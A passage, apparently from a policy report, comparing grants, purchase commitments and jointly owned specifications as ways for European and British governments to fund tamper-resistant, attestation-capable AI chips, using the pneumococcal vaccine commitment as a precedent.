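| Purchase commitment | The producer until it delivers, then the buyer if the chip is already outdated | The buyer sets the specification, but the producer owns the design |
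| Jointly owned specification | The partners share the drafting costs, and each manufacturer risks its own investment | The partners control the text but cannot make anyone build the product |

Grants suit a technology as uncertain as flexHEG because no sensible company would promise to deliver a tamper-proof enclosure that nobody has yet built. The money is often lost, but a failed prototype can still show that an idea does not work before a government makes it compulsory.

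A purchase commitment works better once engineers know roughly how to build the product. In the best-known example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had already developed such vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment mainly gave them a reason to adapt and produce more of them. Confidential computing also exists already, and buyers mostly need more of it. A buyer of AI chips would also have to set the security requirement years ahead but leave the speed open, or it might have to accept a secure but obsolete processor in 2030.

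Joint ownership of a specification gives buyers the most lasting control, because no single company can change the text. If EuroHPC, Britain and other buyers owned an attestation specification together, each could refer to it in its own tenders. EuroHPC already pools money from countries inside and outside the EU, so a joint purchase would not need an entirely new institution. But the partners would have to keep updating the specification, and many governments may not agree on changes quickly enough to keep up with the industry.

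Governments can also use these arrangements in sequence. Europe could start with grants for an open attestation scheme and a trial at an AI Factory that EuroHPC owns. If the trial worked, Europe could make the scheme a condition of the computing time it buys in the gigafactories' second phase. Britain could use the same specification for its 2030 supercomputer. This would cost little compared with the gigafactories, and each payment would depend on results from the previous stage. The plan would be weakest at the last stage, when one of the suppliers would have to decide that the order justified changing its chip.
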